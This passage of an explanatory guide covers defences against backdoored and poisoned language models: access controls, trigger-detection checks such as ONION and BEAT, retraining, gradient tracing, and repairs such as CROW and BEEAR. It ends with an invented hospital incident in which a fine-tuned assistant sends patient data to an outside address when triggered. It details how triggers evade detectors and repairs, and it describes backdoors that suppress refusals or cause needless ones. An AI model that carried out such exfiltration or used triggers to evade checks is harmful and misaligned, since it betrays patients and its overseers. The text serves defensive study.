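| Open only the current user's records in each session | Access | That user's own records |
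| Issue credentials that expire within minutes | Access by someone holding a leaked credential | Whatever they take before it expires |
| Allow connections only to approved addresses | Delivery | Data sent through an approved service, such as e-mail |
| Have a person approve outgoing data | Delivery | Leaks that the person overlooks or can't recognise |
| Plant decoy credentials | Nothing, but using one raises an alarm | Everything, until someone responds |

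Separating users' data has to cover the assistant's stored notes as well as records. If the assistant saves a note about one patient and later loads it into another patient's conversation, the separation fails. A short-lived credential is weak protection on its own, because an attacker's program can use it within seconds. It protects much more if it opens only one patient's record and works only from the hospital's network.

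A list of approved addresses should be as narrow as possible, since approving a whole file-sharing site also approves the attacker's account on it. Decoy keys work because no legitimate program has a reason to use them, but they don't catch every attacker. If the assistant can see four real keys and one decoy, an attacker who tries one at random has only a 20% chance of triggering the alarm, and an attacker who wants only letters will never trigger it.

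None of these controls stops the assistant from showing records to an authorised user. Suppose a doctor who may open all 12,000 letters types the trigger, and the assistant displays 50 of them on her screen. Nobody has to approve this, because nothing leaves the network. This is harmful if she is dishonest or someone has stolen her account. The hospital can limit the harm by capping how many records one account can open in an hour.

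Access controls also can't stop a model from revealing a letter it memorised in training, because the letter is stored in the model's parameters. A patient who is allowed to see only their own records could therefore receive a stranger's letter.

### Checking inputs as they arrive

The controls in the table leave activation alone. Live input checks try to prevent it by finding the trigger before the model acts on it. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, proposed removing words that don't fit their sentence. A small language model measures the sentence's perplexity, then measures it again with each word left out:

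suspicion score = perplexity of the sentence − perplexity without the word

The check deletes any word whose score is above a threshold. Suppose the museum sets the threshold at 100 and tries the check on two questions, with these invented perplexities:

| Question | Word left out | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What time does the museum marigold close on Sunday? | marigold | 310 | 60 | 250 |
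| The same question | Sunday | 310 | 330 | −20 |
| Which room has the painting of marigolds? | marigolds | 80 | 140 | −60 |

The check deletes "marigold" from the first question, and the assistant answers in English. In the second question the word fits the context, so the check keeps it and the backdoor works. A trigger based on style or meaning is even harder to remove, because it may not depend on any particular word. *Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks* (2022) describes a trigger that is a sentence structure, which remains after the check deletes a word or two.

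Qi and colleagues tested ONION on text classifiers with five kinds of backdoor and three datasets. The attack success rate fell by 56 percentage points on average, and accuracy on clean text fell by about one point. In a sample of 912 film-review sentences containing a trigger word, ONION removed the trigger from 76%, and the attack still worked on 38% of the full sample. When the trigger was a whole inserted sentence, ONION lowered the success rate on film reviews by only 22 to 34 points.

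ONION also deleted an average of 0.63 harmless words from each clean sentence, mostly rare ones. These deletions hardly affect the sorting of film reviews, but the rare words in a discharge letter include drug names. The hospital should therefore use such a check to flag text for a person to review, not to edit it.

ONION also works poorly on long documents. *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (2023) reports that ONION could not defend a classifier of full-length film reviews, because removing one word from a long text barely changes its perplexity. The check is also slow, since a 500-word letter needs 501 perplexity measurements.

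Newer checks examine the model's behaviour. One, BEAT, joins the user's input to a harmful request that the model normally refuses. If the model becomes much less likely to refuse, the input probably contains a trigger. BEAT's developers reported an average AUC of 99.6% on backdoors that suppress refusals. Li and colleagues retested it on 11 combinations of model and backdoor, using models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. With the threshold set to allow 5% false alarms, it detected between 0% and 2% of triggered inputs.

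In six of those combinations, the backdoor changed a classifier's label and left refusals alone, so BEAT had no reliable sign to detect. The other five did involve refusals, but three of the models had no safety training. Each threshold was also based on only 50 or 100 clean inputs, so the exact rates are rough. Even so, the hospital can't expect BEAT to detect a backdoor that sends out data and leaves refusals intact. If the hospital handles 2,000 requests a day, a 5% false-alarm rate would give its staff about 100 false alarms to read each day.

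### Going back or retraining

Once the hospital has good reason to think a model is poisoned, the surest repair is to go back to a version saved before the suspect training. That version never learned the backdoor, but it lacks everything useful the model has learned since. In the hospital's release test, doctors accepted far fewer drafts from the original model. If the poison was already in the downloaded model, the hospital has no clean version to restore and needs a model from another source.

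Retraining the earlier version without the suspect data can recover most of the lost ability. The hospital only has to remove enough poisoned examples to stop the backdoor from forming. But it won't know how many that is, so dropping everything from a suspect supplier is safer than dropping only the examples that look wrong.

### Tracing a bad output to training examples

The easiest way to find the suspect supplier is to search the training data for the bad output. If a model contacts a strange web address and 60 training examples contain it, the provenance record shows who supplied them. This won't work if the poisoned data caused the behaviour indirectly, without containing the output, as the passages in *Winter Soldier* did.

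Gradient-based tracing compares the effects of training examples, not their words. A text's gradient lists how the model's loss on that text would change with each parameter. If two texts have similar gradients, training on one also makes the other more likely. For one small training step on an example *z*, the effect on a bad output *y* is:

drop in loss on *y* ≈ η × (gradient of *z* · gradient of *y*)

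Here η is the learning rate, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Suppose a model has only two parameters and the bad output's gradient is (2, 1). An example with the gradient (3, 1) scores 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7, so training on it made the output more likely. An example with the gradient (−1, 2) scores 0. The tracer adds up each example's scores over several saved versions of the model, and a person reads the highest-scoring examples first.

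Computing 20,000 gradients takes roughly as much work as one more pass of training, which the hospital can manage. Storing them is harder, because each gradient for a model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes. The 20,000 gradients would fill 320 terabytes, and gradients for a billion web pages would fill 16 million terabytes. At that scale, a team has to compress the gradients heavily or score only a shortlist of documents, and either way it can miss the poisoned ones.

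A high score suggests that a training example contributed to the behaviour, but doesn't prove it. The formula treats each training step as small and separate, whereas a backdoor comes from the combined effect of many examples. Examples with unusually large gradients can also score high for outputs they have little to do with. To confirm that the suspect examples caused the behaviour, the team has to retrain the model without them and check whether the behaviour disappears.

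That test can also mislead if two writers each supplied enough poison to create the backdoor. Removing either one's work leaves the backdoor in place, so both look innocent. Training a separate model on each writer's examples would expose them. The hospital can train a few extra models, but a developer can't pretrain a large model again for every suspect.

### Repairing a model in place

A team that can't retrain may try to remove the backdoor from the model it has. The simplest method is to continue training on clean data, but it took about 100,000 clean examples to almost eliminate a backdoor in Llama. Two methods from 2024, CROW and BEEAR, try to remove backdoors with a few hundred examples or fewer.

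#### CROW

CROW did badly in the comparison by Halloran and Bhatt, but much better in its developers' own tests. Min, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *CROW*, start from the observation that a trigger makes a model's internal activations change abruptly from one layer to the next. They penalise such changes during a short round of training on 100 clean examples:

total loss = prediction loss + α × average of (1 − cos(layer, previous layer))

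The cosine is 1 when the activations of two neighbouring layers point in the same direction. The method slightly changes each input in the way that most increases the mismatch between layers, then trains the model to keep its layers consistent despite that change. The setting α controls how much weight consistency gets relative to normal training.

They tested it on three chat models with five kinds of trigger. The backdoors made the models either slant their opinions or refuse harmless requests. The table gives averages over the five triggers for two of the models. Another language model scored helpfulness out of 10.

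| Model and planted behaviour | Attack success, no repair | After ordinary training on 100 clean examples | After CROW | Helpfulness, before → after CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 13 billion parameters, slanted opinions | 57.2% | 30.3% | 2.1% | 2.65 → 4.59 |
| Llama, 13 billion parameters, needless refusals | 90.1% | 63.0% | 7.0% | 4.99 → 4.56 |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters, slanted opinions | 53.3% | 42.5% | 1.8% | 3.41 → 3.93 |
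| Mistral, 7 billion parameters, needless refusals | 85.3% | 78.4% | 1.7% | 5.18 → 4.54 |

The repair took less than four minutes on one graphics processor. It brought attack success below 5% in 26 of 30 combinations, though Min and colleagues write that it does so consistently. The highest rate among the four exceptions was 25.0%. In one of the four, raising α lowered the rate from 19.6% to under 3%. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the success rate, so they wouldn't know that α needed raising. Setting α high from the start reduces the model's ability. In a test on a code-writing model, raising α from 5.5 to 11 lowered attack success from 0.9% to zero, but also lowered helpfulness from 3.95 to 3.23.

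In Halloran and Bhatt's comparison, the backdoors removed refusals, and half of the training examples were poisoned, compared with under 1% in the tests by Min and colleagues. Either the backdoors' effect or the higher poisoning rate could explain why CROW did so much worse in Halloran and Bhatt's comparison. Until someone tests the two separately, CROW is a poor choice for restoring lost refusals.

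#### BEEAR

Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *BEEAR*, found that very different triggers all shift a model's internal state in a fairly uniform direction. Their method looks for such a shift without looking for the trigger. It alternates between two steps:

1. Keep the model fixed and find one shift that, when added to the activations at a chosen layer, makes the model start complying with many harmful requests.
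2. Keep the shift in place and train the model to refuse those requests anyway, while also training it on ordinary conversations to preserve its usefulness.

They tried this on eight backdoored models with 7 billion parameters. In the seven whose backdoors removed refusals, attack success fell from 82.5–99.2% to 0–9.2%. The eighth wrote insecure code for 8 of 17 triggered tasks before the repair and for none afterwards. With only 17 tasks, its true rate after the repair could still be as high as 16%. The repair also had an advantage on this model because its examples of insecure code came from the same collection as the attack.

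Helpfulness rose after the repair in all eight models, but partly because the backdoors had damaged them. One model scored 3.62 before the repair and 4.23 after, while the original model scored 6.37. A team should compare a repaired model with the original, or it may mistake a partial recovery for a full one.

Li and colleagues retested BEEAR on smaller models with a backdoor against refusals, and the results varied widely:

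| Model | Attack success before | After BEEAR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 4 billion parameters | 52% | 0% |
| Qwen, 4 billion, instruction-tuned | 21% | 1% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 88% | 55% |
| Llama, 3 billion, instruction-tuned | 2% | 4% |

BEEAR made almost no difference on a smaller Llama model. Attack success in the instruction-tuned Llama model rose by 20.2 points on a second set of harmful requests. Li and colleagues suggest that BEEAR needs a model that already refuses reliably, because it uses the model's own refusals as examples. That may explain the weak results on the untuned Llama models, but it doesn't explain why the tuned one got worse.

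#### Repairs that make things worse

Other methods delete or adjust parameters directly. Antidote deletes the parameters that seem most responsible for harmful answers. In one Llama model tested by Li and colleagues, it raised the backdoor's success rate from 64% to 98% and increased compliance with harmful requests without the trigger from 4% to 88%. Safe LoRA adjusts a fine-tuned adapter to bring it closer to the changes that safety training makes. In a Qwen model that sorts news articles, it lowered accuracy from 90% to 58%, and the backdoor still worked 99.8% of the time.

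A team that has found the trigger can repair the model more directly by training it on examples that pair the trigger with proper answers. This overwrites one backdoor but may leave others. Before using any repair, the team should test it on a copy of the model in which it has planted a backdoor, so that it can measure how much of that backdoor remains.

### An incident at the hospital

Suppose the hospital also runs a support assistant that answers patients' questions about appointments. The hospital fine-tuned it on 6,000 past conversations, 700 of them supplied by an outside call centre. The assistant can look up a patient's appointments and open web pages to give directions. The firewall reports connections to addresses that aren't on an approved list, but doesn't block them yet. At 10:05 on a Tuesday, it reports a connection to an address nobody recognises.

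**Isolation.** The engineer on duty blocks all the assistant's outgoing connections, turns off its tools and directs patients to the telephone line. She also blocks the address for the rest of the hospital. She leaves the server running because shutting it down could destroy evidence in its memory.

To preserve evidence, the team copies the model, its standing instructions, the conversation, the tool calls, the network logs and the training data, and records a hash of each file. The logs show eight earlier connections to the same address over six weeks, which were listed in reports that nobody had read. Each of the nine requests contained a different patient's name and appointment, and came from a conversation in which the patient had asked about bringing an interpreter.

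The team then replays the latest conversation on a sealed copy of the system, with an invented patient and no real network:

| Model | Input | Attempts to contact the address, of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Current assistant | The full conversation | 46 |
| Current assistant | The same conversation without the question about an interpreter | 0 |
| Version before fine-tuning | The full conversation | 0 |

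The last row makes prompt injection unlikely, and the results together point to a backdoor from fine-tuning with an ordinary topic as its trigger.

**Credentials.** The hospital replaces every credential the assistant could read, including those that don't appear in the nine requests, since a poisoned model can disguise what it sends. It isolates the assistant first so that the new credentials can't leak too. It also searches its logs for outsiders using the old credentials. Nobody has used the decoy key, but that doesn't prove the real keys are safe.

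**Choice of repair.** A search finds the address in 58 training conversations, all from one account at the call centre. The hospital uses the version from before fine-tuning to answer general questions, without access to appointments. It then fine-tunes that version on the 5,300 conversations that didn't come from the call centre.

The hospital decides against editing the poisoned model. Zeng and colleagues warn that BEEAR may work less well when the attacker's goal, such as producing particular web addresses, differs from the behaviours the defender lists. The hospital could now list this behaviour, but it doesn't know what else the same account may have taught the model. Retraining on 5,300 conversations is also cheap.

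**Retesting.** The team replays the conversation 300 times with different wording, and the retrained assistant never tries to contact the address. It could still do so in about 1% of such conversations (3 ÷ 300). The team repeats the full release test, including the planted backdoors, and checks that the assistant still answers questions about interpreters correctly. Before reconnecting the assistant, the hospital sets the firewall to block unapproved addresses.

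The engineer tells the hospital's data protection officer about the breach on Tuesday morning, before anyone knows the cause. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation normally has 72 hours after becoming aware of a personal data breach to notify the supervisory authority, so the hospital reports what it knows by Friday morning and adds the rest later. It includes the eight unread firewall reports, because the authority will probably ask when the hospital could have known. It tells the nine patients what the requests contained. It also warns the call centre, whose other customers may have trained models on conversations from the same account.
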